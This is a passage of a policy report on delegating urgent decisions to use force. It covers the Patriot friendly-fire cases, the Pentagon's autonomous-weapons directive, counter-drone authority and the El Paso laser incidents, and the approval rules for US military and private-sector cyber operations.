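Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in the first two weeks of the Iraq war. On 23 March 2003 a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew sent an electronic query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

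The Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found that the crew had followed their rules. The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad, because they covered the many types in use worldwide instead of the threat Iraq posed. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery was also working alone because its communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew could not compare their screen with anyone else's. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

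On 2 April a Patriot killed Lieutenant Nathan White in an American F/A-18. This time the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Scharre relates that units were by then keeping their launchers on standby as a precaution. When the false track appeared, a command post ordered a battery to make its launchers ready, but did not order it to fire. Because the battery was in automatic mode, the missiles launched as soon as the launchers were ready. The people involved thought a human would still decide whether to fire.

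The Defense Science Board, which advises the secretary of defense, published a review of Patriot's performance in January 2005. It found that electronic identification of friendly aircraft had worked badly, a weakness the military already knew about from exercises, and that batteries had too little information from the rest of the air-defence network. It also criticised the system's largely automatic operation and the Army's training of crews to trust the software. The board thought this way of operating suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq launched few missiles and many coalition aircraft were in the air. It recommended more operator involvement, with changes to software, displays and training.

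Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, successfully in the board's judgement, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. They also fired on two friendly aircraft, an error rate of about one in 20,000 sorties, though not every sortie passed near a battery. Yet those two aircraft made up 18 per cent of the eleven targets engaged. This is the problem of rare attacks from the break-even model, and improving the classifier only partly solves it. A battery can also check its data against that of neighbouring batteries or stay out of automatic mode when nothing suggests an attack.

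Automatic fire at ballistic missiles may still have been worthwhile judged by lives alone, since three airmen died and a single Iraqi missile had killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Saudi Arabia in 1991. The rule against anti-radiation missiles is much harder to defend. Aircraft usually carry such missiles, and the Iraqi air force did not fly in 2003, so the rule that led to the deaths of the Tornado's crew protected the battery against almost no real threat. Each standing instruction needs its own estimate of how often the real threat will appear, because a commander who judged the system as a whole would miss this difference.

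More operator involvement also helps less than one might hope. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied Patriot crews for years, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people supervise automation badly when they have little to do. They watch a screen for long periods, then have seconds to overrule a machine they have rarely seen make a mistake. An operator who approves everything the system proposes has only formal authority, like the uninformed boss in Aghion and Tirole's model.

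### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. Both versions define an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator (Human Rights Watch, 2023). Senior officials must review certain new autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

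The policy makes an exception for defence against attacks that are too fast or too numerous. The Department of Defense's older text let human-supervised systems select and engage targets "for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks", as long as they did not select people as targets. It covered the defence of installations and vehicles with people in them, and in practice applied to weapons like Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot.

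The 2023 version keeps this exception and, according to DefenseScoop (2023), also exempts supervised defence of deployed drones and robotic vehicles from the senior review. Breaking Defense reported that the analyst Zachary Kallenborn thought this made it easier to develop an armed robot. The addition also weakens the reason for the exception, which was originally to save the people a missile would kill. Defending an empty vehicle prevents much less harm, but a mistaken shot is just as harmful.

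The exception allows only equipment to be targeted, but this limit would not have prevented the deaths of 2003. Patriot's computers classified a Tornado with two men in it as a missile, which counts as equipment. A limit on targets is only as reliable as the classification it depends on. The directive lists software errors, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations among the possible causes of failure.

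Even senior officers have misread US policy on autonomous weapons. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, a division chief in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that the policy required a human within the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he was "simply wrong". An essay in War on the Rocks says that the policy prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, and that the important human judgement comes when somebody authorises force before deploying the weapon.

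The 2023 version of the directive appears to still be in force in 2026. GlobalSpec's catalogue of technical standards lists no later edition in its entry *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. This is weak evidence, because catalogues lag behind new editions and a department can waive parts of a directive without reissuing it.

### Who may shoot down a drone over the United States

The case for automatic defence is strongest at sea, where nearly everything that approaches a warship at high speed is a threat, and weaker over an American city, where almost nothing in the air is. Federal law also treats a drone as an aircraft and makes it a crime to destroy one, so anyone who wants to shoot down a drone needs an exemption from Congress.

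Congress has granted counter-drone authority piecemeal. Section 130i of Title 10 of the U.S. Code lets the secretary of defense authorise the armed forces to disable or destroy a drone that threatens certain military sites and missions. A 2018 law lets the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice do the same for certain facilities, events and operations, including some of the work of Customs and Border Protection (CBP). Both laws require a department to coordinate with the FAA before implementing the authority in a way that might affect aviation safety.

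Congress widened the group again in December 2025, when the SAFER SKIES Act, part of the annual defence law, extended counter-drone powers to state, local, tribal and territorial police and to prison agencies, provided that their officers have federal training and use approved equipment. These agencies can react faster than a federal team that has to travel, but more people must now distinguish a hostile drone from a hobbyist's and keep the FAA informed.

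### El Paso, February 2026

The first well-publicised failure of coordination involved federal agencies, which had held these powers for years. Late on 10 February 2026 the FAA ordered a ten-day closure of the airspace within 10 miles of El Paso International Airport, up to 18,000 feet. It lifted the order the next morning, after about eight hours. Officials disagree about the cause of the closure.

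Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed a drone flown by a Mexican drug cartel, and said the government had neutralised the threat. Muntean, Bertrand and colleagues (2026), in *Surprise US military plans to use counter-drone laser triggered El Paso airspace*, a CNN report, cite several sources who said the Pentagon wanted to use a high-energy laser against drones near the airport before the FAA had assessed the danger to airliners. The agencies had arranged to discuss it on 20 February, and the closure was due to end the next day. CNN's explanation is more convincing, because the general in charge of homeland defence had told senators in 2024 that drones crossed the border more than a thousand times a month, and none of those incursions had shut a major airport. An industry official gave Langford, Birenbaum and Nguyen (2026), in *Texas U.S. Senator Ted Cruz reacts to brief FAA closure*,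 a related explanation, that the military was flying its own drones nearby without telling the FAA where.

NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026) quotes an unnamed official as saying that the Pentagon had let CBP use the laser, and that CBP had shot down a suspected cartel drone earlier that week. The object now appeared to have been a party balloon, though that claim rests on this one anonymous source.

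*Flights resume at El Paso airport as FAA lifts temporary closure order* (Dreier, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the FAA had told the Pentagon it needed 24 hours for a safety assessment and would otherwise have to close the airspace. A crew cannot wait that long when a drone appears, but the laser's location, its range and the airport's flight paths were all known beforehand, so the agencies could have done the assessment once and relied on it afterwards. The Pentagon seems to have tried to avoid consulting the FAA.

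The FAA then used its own advance authority to close the airspace without first telling the White House, the city or the airport. The closure was reversible, but it led to 14 cancelled flights and 13 delays, and some medical evacuation flights were diverted more than 40 miles to Las Cruces. If the laser really did endanger airliners, that disruption was reasonable, though warning the hospitals would have reduced it.

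Two weeks later, the military used a laser to shoot down a drone that belonged to CBP, according to lawmakers cited in *US military uses laser to take down CBP drone, lawmakers say* (Funk and Toropin, 2026). The FAA closed more airspace around Fort Hancock, about 50 miles southeast of El Paso. The press has identified the targets of two laser shots, apparently a balloon and the CBP drone. Successful shots may have attracted less attention, so these two cases don't show how often crews make mistakes. Still, missing identification also contributed to the loss of the Tornado, and a federal agency should find its own government's drones easier to identify than a cartel's.

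In March the Pentagon and the FAA agreed to test the anti-drone lasers in New Mexico (Ding 2026, *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico*). By June Congressman Gabe Vasquez was still seeking an official report on how the agencies had coordinated (Lopez 2026, *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport*).

On 16 October 2026 the Departments of Transportation, War and Homeland Security jointly imposed a temporary ban on unauthorised drones along the U.S.-Mexico border (Lopez, 2026, *New temporary drone restriction set for U.S.-Mexico border*). It applies up to 400 feet above the ground and 1.15 miles into the United States (Gallegos, 2026, *El Paso drone operators impacted by new FAA drone restrictions*). The ban gives laser crews a simpler rule for when to fire, because an unauthorised drone in that strip is breaking the rules whatever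 its pilot intends. It does not help them recognise a balloon, and they can spare an authorised drone only if somebody has told them it is there.

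## Approval of American military cyber operations, 2012 to 2026

The Pentagon and the FAA disagreed in El Paso over whom the military had to consult before it fired a laser. American agencies have disagreed for much longer over whom it must consult before a hacking operation. An operation against a foreign hacker may disrupt a computer that belongs to a private company in an uninvolved country, so diplomats, intelligence officers and police all want a say, and consulting them takes time. In 2012 President Obama kept the most sensitive of these decisions for himself. In 2018 President Trump let his defense secretary make many of them, and officials have argued ever since about how much of that authority to take back.

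### What Presidential Policy Directive 20 covered

Obama's rules are usually called PPD-20, short for Presidential Policy Directive 20. Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, made the full text, the White House's *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, public in 2013. It is still technically classified, according to *President Biden's Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations* (Lin, 2022), an article by a Stanford researcher on cyber policy.

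The directive distinguishes four main kinds of activity. Suppose a foreign hacker is using a rented server in a third country to attack an American power company.

- Network defence is protective work that owners do on their own systems or allow others to do there. The power company blocks the server's address.
- Cyber collection is spying. An American agency secretly enters the server to read what is on it.
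- A defensive cyber effects operation changes or disrupts something outside the government's own networks to counter an imminent threat, an ongoing attack or other malicious activity. The agency breaks into the server and deletes the hacker's program.
- An offensive cyber effects operation is any other operation meant to have such effects, for instance one that disables a foreign radar before an air raid.

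Most of PPD-20 concerned defensive and offensive operations. It did not change network defence or the existing procedures for collection. It also defined a subset of defensive operations, "nonintrusive" countermeasures, which avoid breaking into anyone's computer and have the minimum effect needed to reduce the threat.

Defensive and offensive operations differ in purpose, so the same command sent to the same server could be either. Deleting a hacker's program is defensive if it stops a current attack, and probably offensive if the aim is to weaken the hacker's group in general. In both cases, the server's owner or the government of the country where it is located sees a break-in.

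Whether an operation needed presidential approval depended mainly on its likely consequences. Obama had to approve any operation, including spying, that was reasonably likely to have "significant consequences", which the directive defined as loss of life, significant damage to property, significant retaliation against the United States, or serious harm to American foreign policy or the American economy. The head of the agency proposing the operation judged whether such consequences were likely.

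| Expected result | Who approved it under PPD-20 | Emergency exception |
|---|---|---|
| Significant consequences reasonably likely | The president | None |
| Effects inside the United States | The president | An agency head could act first |
| Effects in a foreign country that had not consented | The president, unless the operation belonged to a military action he had approved or was an act of self-defence | An agency head could act in self-defence, and the government would notify the country afterwards |
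| None of these | The department, through its existing procedures | Not needed |

For operations in the last row, a department still had to coordinate its plans with the State, Justice and Homeland Security departments, the intelligence agencies and others, including the CIA's senior officer in any country where it expected effects. Policy disputes could go up to a committee of the departments' deputy heads, and then to one of the heads themselves. Defensive operations were meant for threats that network defence or the police could not deal with in time, although a senior committee could approve one that had enough of an advantage over other methods.

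To limit the number of separate decisions, Obama's staff wanted each policy decision to be broad enough to guide later proposals with the same risks. They also asked departments to write criteria for responding to persistent malicious activity. The president would approve them once, as a standing rule limited to the minimum necessary action and to responses unlikely to have significant consequences. Obama's directive therefore already contained some pre-delegation, and the later argument was over how much more to allow.

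### Emergency Cyber Actions

For sudden attacks, PPD-20 created the Emergency Cyber Action, a defensive operation that an agency head could order when there was no time to get the president's approval. The directive gave new authority only to the defense secretary. Other agency heads could use the procedure only if they already had suitable powers, and everybody had to follow procedures approved by the president. Before acting, the agency head had to determine seven things:

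1. The action was necessary in self-defence under international law, to prevent imminent loss of life or significant damage. The damage had to have an enduring national impact on the government's essential functions, critical infrastructure and key resources, or the mission of American forces.
2. Network defence or law enforcement would be insufficient or would come too late, and no activity that was already approved would be more appropriate.
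3. The action was reasonably likely not to have significant consequences.
4. It was meant to be "nonlethal in purpose, action, and consequence".
5. Its size, scope and duration went no further than the threat required.
6. The agency had coordinated it, when practicable, with the other departments and intelligence agencies concerned.
7. It was consistent with the Constitution and with other American laws and policies, including the president's orders.

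The agency head then had to report to the president, through the national security adviser, as soon as feasible. If he had not had time to coordinate with other agencies, he had to notify them as soon as possible afterwards so that they could help with the response and recovery.

Operations with effects inside the United States also required circumstances in which network defence, law enforcement and military support to civil authorities could not prevent the harm. An attack on a power company through hijacked computers in Ohio would therefore have been harder to stop with such an operation than one through computers in Bulgaria.

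Like Eisenhower, Obama delegated authority for moments when circumstances did not permit a decision by the president. But Eisenhower's commanders could use nuclear weapons, while the third finding limited Obama's officials to actions they judged unlikely to have significant consequences. That finding was also stricter than the ordinary test, which required an agency head to go to the president only if he thought significant consequences were reasonably likely. In an emergency he had to conclude that they were unlikely, and he had less time to do it.

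That judgement could be hard. If the server attacking the power company also hosted a foreign hospital's records, patients might die if it were shut down, and the agency head might not know the hospital existed. He also had to consider retaliation, so he had to guess how another government would react, perhaps before he knew which government was involved. PPD-20 required only reasonable efforts, under the circumstances, to identify the attacker and the people the operation might affect.

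The authority to order an Emergency Cyber Action was also limited to the heads of departments and agencies, whereas every American warship captain can fire in self-defence. Consultation took 60 minutes of the hypothetical two-hour approval chain described earlier, so the chain would still take an hour if the defense secretary skipped that step and spent as long deciding as the president would have. That might be fast enough to stop an intruder working by hand through a power company's network, but probably not software that spreads by itself in minutes.

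### The 2018 memorandum

In 2018 Trump replaced PPD-20 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which his national security adviser, John Bolton, had pushed for. In his memoir, Bolton described the approval process he inherited as "frozen solid", according to *Biden administration is studying whether to scale back Trump-era cyber authorities*, a 2022 report from the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop. He blamed the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies for wanting a stranglehold on the Pentagon, and the Pentagon for wanting no oversight.

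Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in Obama's White House, conceded that decisions were sometimes slow but denied that they were excessively slow. He said an ally that moves faster may simply weigh the risks differently. Christopher Painter, the State Department's senior cyber official at the time, thought delays were sometimes the Pentagon's fault.

PPD-20 did not require agencies to agree unanimously, although Lin cites a public source that describes it as a policy of consensus among agencies. It gave many agencies a chance to object, and unresolved policy conflicts went to senior committees. An agency that wanted to stop an operation could therefore usually delay it, and a delayed operation may lose its target.

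The text of NSPM-13 is secret, so outsiders know it only through people who have read it. The most cited description is from Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who said in a March 2020 speech that it allowed the delegation of "well-defined authorities" to the defense secretary for "time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace". According to Lin, a member of the Joint Staff explained that the person who received the authority could also make coordination and approval decisions that would otherwise go to the National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and military policy. That may be the larger change, because an official who must consult others has to wait for them unless he can decide when the consultation is over.

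The Washington Post reported, according to Lin's summary, that in practice the Pentagon could override an objection from the State Department without giving a reason and without the White House knowing. Under PPD-20, such a dispute could have gone to the White House committees.

The Joint Staff member said in 2018 that some decisions would always remain with the president, and that senior officials would settle the rest in a discussion of risk. Sean Plankey, who worked on offensive cyber weapons before joining Trump's White House staff, told CyberScoop in *State to gain more ability to monitor DOD cyber ops* that it was a common mistake to think NSPM-13 let the Pentagon act unilaterally. He said it contained "checks and balances" but did not specify them.

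### The 2019 defence authorization act

Congress had already passed the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019 in August 2018, and three of its sections concern cyber operations. The co-chairs of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a cyber policy body created by Congress, had helped draft the act, and they described these sections in the commission's *Letter to Joseph R. Biden, President of the United States* (2022).

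- Section 1632 affirmed the defense secretary's authority to conduct military activities and operations in cyberspace.
- Section 1636 made it American policy to use offensive cyber operations to deter hostile ones if possible and respond to them when necessary.
- Section 1642 provided specific authority for "active defense" against China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

The legislation of that period also classed digital operations as a "traditional military activity", according to The Record's *DOD cyber policy nominee vows to ‘revaluate’ offensive cyber guardrails*. American law requires a formal presidential finding for each covert action but exempts traditional military activities. Without that classification, lawyers could have argued that a secret operation on a foreign server was a covert action and needed the president's signature, whatever authority he had delegated to the Pentagon.

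The drafters said that Congress clearly wanted the military to be more agile. They credited the act with making the improvements in offensive operations possible, and wrote that Trump created NSPM-13 after it passed. Voters and foreign governments could read what Congress had authorised, but Trump's memorandum, which determined who would approve an operation, was not public.

### What remains secret

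Representative Jim Langevin told MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, that members of Congress waited more than 17 months to see NSPM-13. The Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Armed Services Committee asked for it in a joint letter in February 2019. When it still had not arrived, Congress required the administration to hand it over in the next defence act, which Trump signed that December. The act also required the defence secretary to give the defence committees, by 1 March 2020, a written summary of all named military cyber operations in 2019.

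After reading the memorandum, Langevin said he was more confident that it contained the necessary checks, though he could not say what they were. His reassurance deserves some weight because he was a Democrat who had spent a year trying to get the memorandum from a Republican administration.

The public still does not know which authorities the defense secretary received, how far down he may delegate them, or whether anything like the seven findings survives. NSPM-13 and at least one amendment, NSPM-21, are classified. Politico reported that NSPM-13 figured in a draft executive order from Trump's first term that would have directed the defense secretary to seize voting machines. CyberScoop mentions this without explaining the connection, which may have been a stretch by whoever wrote the draft. Because the memorandum is secret, people outside government cannot check claims about the authority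 it grants, whether supporters or critics make them.

### Did it make operations faster?

There are public figures for how many cyber operations the American military carries out, but not for how long approval takes. General Joshua Rudd, head of Cyber Command, which handles the military's hacking and network defence, told a House committee in April 2026 that it had carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025. That was 25 per cent more than in 2024, which implies about 6,400 that year. He did not elaborate on the figures, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026).

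These figures are weak evidence about the effect of NSPM-13 because they begin six years after Trump signed it, and a comparison would need figures from 2017 or earlier. Rudd also did not define "mission". If the total includes defensive work that Cyber Command does on allied networks at those countries' invitation, many of the missions would have needed little White House attention under PPD-20 either. Langevin asked in 2020 for measures of success beyond the number of operations, but the Pentagon was still reporting that number six years later.

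Eight thousand missions a year is about 22 a day. A White House committee that spent half an hour on each would have to sit for eleven hours every day. This suggests that somebody below the president has to make most of the decisions, though it does not show that NSPM-13 delegated the right ones.

Named operations are more informative, though some do not bear on delegation. Officials have acknowledged Cyber Command's part in the strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities, the removal of Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela and the 2026 war with Iran, all major military actions under the president's authority. PPD-20 explicitly left commanders free to use cyber operations specified in a military action that the president had approved and the agencies had already coordinated, so such operations did not need NSPM-13. In written testimony to the Senate, Rudd (2026) credited Cyber Command's work to the "Service-like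 authorities" that Congress had granted it. Such authorities concern running a force, including training it and buying its equipment, rather than approving operations.

The best-known operation under the delegated authority took place in 2018, when Cyber Command disrupted internet access at a Russian "troll farm" that had spread disinformation around the 2016 election. The Solarium co-chairs wrote that the new policies were reportedly used "with great effect" against Russian information operations in 2018 and 2020. The 2018 operation shows that the Pentagon used its new authority within months, but it is weaker evidence of speed in an emergency, because election dates are known years ahead.

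Ukraine would be a better test, since Russian hackers gave no notice of what they would attack next. In November 2022 a person briefed on the White House discussions said that Cyber Command had achieved "a bunch of good wins" there by moving quickly, according to CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon*. The source is anonymous and described no particular operation, and the Pentagon was then using those successes to argue for keeping its authority.

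Several former officials have testified that the approval process improved. Gary Corn, whose criticism of the rules of engagement appeared earlier, was Cyber Command's general counsel until 2019 and calls NSPM-13 key to the command's success. Mark Montgomery, a former Senate aide who helped write the 2018 legislation, says decisions came very slowly before then. James Lewis of CSIS, a Washington research institute, says the State Department hampered operations by taking a long time to agree. They are well informed and their accounts agree, but most of them helped create the arrangement or worked under it. None of them gave a figure for how long an approval took before or after 2018.

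NSPM-13 therefore very likely removed steps from the approval chain, and Cyber Command likely acted more often as a result. Any evidence that the change stopped attacks the old process would have let through is mostly secret. Public evidence of harm is equally scarce. The critics quoted in 2022 worried about offending allies, but none described a specific delegated operation that had gone wrong.

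### The dispute of 2022

President Biden's National Security Council began reviewing NSPM-13 in early 2022. One person briefed on the plans exaggerated in telling CyberScoop that the delegation was unprecedented because, outside combat, commanders are supposed to check with the White House before using any other kind of weapon. The standing rules of engagement let American commanders shoot in self-defence anywhere in the world, and generals had standing authority to order the destruction of a hijacked airliner. The comparison is fairer for operations that the United States initiates, since no captain may fire on a foreign port on his own judgment that it would weaken an enemy.

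The State Department was mainly concerned about third countries. A Russian hacker may work through a server in a country that knows nothing about it, and the Pentagon may want to disable that server. The two departments had disagreed since 2018 about whether, and how often, to tell such countries. PPD-20's rule on consent would often have required telling them, but NSPM-13 largely prevented diplomats from doing so.

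Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a research institute, said that many allies, especially the French, disliked American operations on foreign networks. Some feared that an operation in their territory would drag them into a quarrel with Russia or China. Daniel added that cyberspace has no agreed rule about sovereignty like the rules for flying over another country. Other governments can claim a right to do whatever the United States does there. He wanted the level of review to rise with the diplomatic risk, the damage and the chance of setting a precedent.

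Defenders of the delegation replied that requiring much more consultation would defeat its purpose. Corn told CyberScoop that making the National Security Council decide individual cases would mean "basically undermining the objective of delegation". He did not object in principle to notifying third countries, and noted that the Pentagon reviews every proposed operation for compliance with the law. General Paul Nakasone, then head of Cyber Command, warned Congress that significant changes could affect the command's work. The Solarium co-chairs argued that even an attempt to weaken NSPM-13 would make adversaries doubt that the United States was willing to use its cyber weapons.

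Corn is right that permission is no longer given in advance if it must be confirmed each time. His argument is weaker against review during planning, because offensive operations are often slow to prepare. PPD-20 notes that developing access and tools for a new target may take considerable time and effort. Suppose Cyber Command needs three weeks to get into a server, and the State Department needs five days to decide whether to tell the country where the server is located. If both start on the same day, the State Department causes no delay. If it learns of the plan only when the hackers are ready, it delays the operation by five days. Representative Mike Gallagher, a Solarium co-chair, objected to oversight "in the midst of the execution phase", an objection that is compatible with earlier review.

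Careful timing does not remove the danger of a leak, because a foreign government that learns of an operation may tell somebody who warns the target. The Pentagon's supporters repeatedly raised concerns about operational security. Careful timing also does not help when a new attack appears and Cyber Command already has the means to stop it. Painter, who wanted the White House back in charge, granted that a "flaming ball of cyber death" needs an immediate response, but argued that most situations leave time to plan and to choose among diplomatic, economic and military tools.

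### Lin's framing

Lin thought that both sides, which disagreed about whether the White House or the Pentagon should approve offensive operations, should have asked which operations each should approve. He compared cyber operations with the use of nuclear weapons, which a president must decide on because it involves trade-offs between national objectives and a risk of escalation that only elected leaders should accept. The effects of a cyber operation can range from barely noticeable to severe, and the attacker largely controls them. Lin would require the president's approval only where effects of strategic significance are reasonably likely, which he thinks is rare.

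He suggested, for example, that operations that could affect an adversary's command and control of nuclear weapons should need explicit presidential authority, but that operations against satellites should not, unless the satellites are part of that nuclear system.

Like PPD-20, Lin's test sends an operation to the president if a serious result is reasonably likely, but the two differ on what counts as serious. Obama's list included serious harm to foreign policy, so a bad enough quarrel with France over a disabled server in Marseille would have qualified. Under Lin's test it probably would not. Much of the 2022 dispute is about whether the president should decide when to risk a quarrel with an ally, or whether such quarrels are an ordinary consequence of operations that the Pentagon may accept on the country's behalf.

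Both tests have the weakness that somebody must predict the effects. If an American operation disables a satellite or communications link that also carries nuclear warnings, the operators may learn of this effect only from the other side's reaction. The person predicting the effects also tends to be the one who wants to proceed.

Lin also proposed publishing more of the rules. Jacquelyn Schneider, a colleague who considers escalation in cyberspace less likely than he does, agreed that the policy should make clear what the Pentagon may do on its own authority. The rules Lin had in mind concern American actions rather than the enemy's, so publishing them would carry little of the usual risk that an enemy could exploit a known trigger. Telling Russia that only the president can order interference with its nuclear command system might well make a crisis safer.

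### The revision

The first compromise, in May 2022, gave the State Department more opportunity to monitor operations and to comment on notices to third countries. It also required the Pentagon to keep the State Department and the White House informed of Cyber Command's reasons for going ahead despite an objection. Diplomats pressed for more over the following months, but CyberScoop reported that by November the Pentagon had kept the main parts of its authority.

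An unnamed senior official said that, under two new provisions, the Pentagon would send the White House details of planned operations well in advance, and agencies could challenge an operation through a "documented dispute resolution process". The provisions mainly ended the Pentagon's ability to override an objection without anyone outside the Pentagon knowing. Neither gave the State Department a veto. A defense secretary who has to put his reasons in writing will probably overrule fewer good objections, even if he always makes the final decision.

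This is close to what the argument about timing supports, since the White House gets its information during planning and the Pentagon makes the final decision. It is unclear how the rule works when an operation can't be planned "well in advance", such as a response to an attack that began that morning. The details are classified, and an exception for emergencies would be an obvious thing to include.

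The revised memorandum went to Biden for review that month. CyberScoop corrected its article to make clear that he had not yet signed it, though he probably did later. Cooper and Chertoff (2026) write in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* that NSPM-13 "and successor policies" replaced PPD-20, but they do not name the successor policies.

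### The re-examination of 2025 and 2026

Officials had called NSPM-13 fast when they introduced it in 2018, but Trump's second administration wanted to revisit the rules out of concern that they might now be too slow. At her confirmation hearing in 2025, Katherine Sutton, Trump's nominee to run cyber policy at the Pentagon, told senators that NSPM-13 and the related legislation needed re-evaluation because of the increasing speed of cyberattacks and the effects of AI.

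Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025) reported in December that the White House planned to examine and revise NSPM-13 alongside its new cyber strategy. The plans also covered two other policies, one on responding to major cyber incidents in the United States and one on protecting critical infrastructure. The report relied on four anonymous people, who cautioned that some of the plans were fluid. One described a clear intent to "take off the kid gloves" in agencies that already had legal authority to hack. A White House spokesperson declined to comment on decisions not yet made.

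The strategy was due in January and came out on 6 March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026). No announcement about NSPM-13 seems to have followed. In April Sutton, by then in office, gave the House a long written statement on cyber policy. *Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton* (2026) described a new Pentagon strategy and a reorganisation of Cyber Command, and argued that a purely defensive posture was no longer sufficient. Sutton also wanted AI to automate "lower risk" work that human operators do now. She did not mention a new approval process. But she still called the president's strategy "forthcoming" six weeks after its release, so her statement may not have been a careful account of where every policy stood.

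Two later documents could be mistaken for the outcome. The first is a memorandum on protecting the government's own sensitive systems, reported in HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems*. Trump restarted the numbering of his memoranda in his second term, so a second-term memorandum numbered 13 could be unrelated to the one from 2018. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) summarises the second document, signed in August 2026, which covers law enforcement and private companies, not the military's authority.

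As of late 2026, the defense secretary most likely still approves time-sensitive operations under the 2018 arrangement, with whatever changes Biden made. No replacement has been announced, but this is only weak evidence that the arrangement remains in place, because an administration that kept the original from Congress for 17 months could also have replaced it secretly.

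## The 2026 American memorandum on private firms and Japan's 2025 cyber law

NSPM-13 speeds up only the military's operations. Two newer measures allow more people to disrupt an attacker's computers. A memorandum President Trump signed on 12 August 2026 brings private American companies into hacking operations against foreign criminals. A 2025 Japanese law lets the police and the Self-Defence Forces, Japan's military, break into a hostile server and disable it. More operators can handle more cases, but whether they act sooner in an urgent case depends on whose approval they need.

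### How the American programme works

The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) puts the National Coordination Center, a federal command centre for operations against international crime, in charge of the programme. The attorney general and the secretary of homeland security each appoint one of its two executive directors. A company that wants to take part signs a contract with the Department of Justice or the Department of Homeland Security. The departments vet its technical skill, past performance, staff and buildings. The company may then spy on a criminal group's computers or carry out cyber effects operations against them.

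An operation would go through these steps:

1. The company learns of a foreign criminal group from its own work, a private client or a police agency.
2. It proposes an operation to the centre on a standard form.
3. Officials check the proposal against the plans of other law-enforcement and intelligence agencies and of the State, Treasury and War departments.
4. The two directors consult each other, review the proposal and approve it in writing.
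5. The company acts on the government's behalf and under its supervision.

The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure somebody, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. Obama's rules required his own approval for a longer list of consequences. An operation that wrecked a foreign bank's computers and provoked a furious protest would probably have needed the president's approval under Obama's rules, but under Trump's, two officials could approve it after hearing from the State Department.

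A company that discovers it has gone beyond the approved limits, for example by acting against an American or a computer in the United States, must stop and notify the centre, which notifies the Justice Department. The company must also follow procedures that limit what it keeps of mistakenly collected data. These requirements help only once the company discovers its mistake, and by then it may already have erased a disk.

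The two departments may also, but need not, require a bond of at least $1 million. That sum would matter to a start-up but hardly to a large contractor, and the administration wants both in the programme. A company forfeits the bond only if it breaks its contract, so one that follows an approved plan and destroys the wrong server keeps its money.

### Approval for every operation

The two directors have delegated authority because they can approve operations without going back to the attorney general or the president each time. The companies have none, and their contracts never let them act alone, since the directors must review and approve each operation beforehand. The memorandum adds operators but keeps case-by-case approval, so it is not pre-delegation. A law-firm briefing, Mondaq's *Trump Administration Directs Establishment Of Program For Private-Sector Participation In Cyber Operations*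 (2026), likewise finds no permission for companies to "hack back" on their own.

There is a legal reason for this. Section 1030 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, the main American law against hacking, exempts authorised investigative, protective and intelligence work by law-enforcement agencies. Trump's memorandum describes the companies' operations in nearly the same words and puts those operations under government control. A company that acted on its own judgement could lose the exemption that makes its work legal.

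Adding operators shortens the wait only if a shortage of operators is causing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that government teams can prepare two operations a week and companies raise the total to twenty. If the directors need half a working day to review each proposal, they can approve ten a week, and the backlog grows by ten each week. The memorandum requires the centre to use automation to streamline the programme, which might shorten the paperwork, but the directors still have to review every proposal.

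The programme could speed up detection, which advance authority does not affect. A security company may notice a criminal group on a client's network days before any agency does, and it can now propose a response. But the memorandum provides very little for the most urgent cases. A company that discovers an imminent attack on critical infrastructure must notify the centre immediately, but the memorandum does not authorise it to stop the attack.

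Suppose a company has approval to watch a gang's server and sees, at two in the morning, that the gang is about to lock a hospital's files. Deleting the gang's program would be an effects operation, which the company has no approval to carry out. In the hypothetical two-hour chain from the beginning of this report, consultation, decision and transmission would still take 98 minutes after the company reported what it saw.

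The directors might be able to avoid this by approving a conditional plan, under which the company watches the server and deletes the program if the gang starts to use it. The published text does not rule out such a plan, which would amount to pre-delegation for a single operation. These plans would be less likely if the standard proposal forms had no space for conditional steps.

### The missing procedures

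The directors had 60 days, until 11 October 2026, to write the programme's operating procedures. No text seems to have been published by late November. Four days after the deadline, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the administration was still laying the groundwork and had not settled how to pay or protect the companies.

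That suggests the procedures were late, but they could also exist in secret. The memorandum does not require the directors to publish them, and the parts on workflow and choosing targets must conform to a classified annex. It is therefore unknown whether the procedures contain a faster route for urgent cases. The directors must also report on the programme within 180 days, by 8 February 2027, but that report goes to two White House officials.

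### Companies acting on their own services

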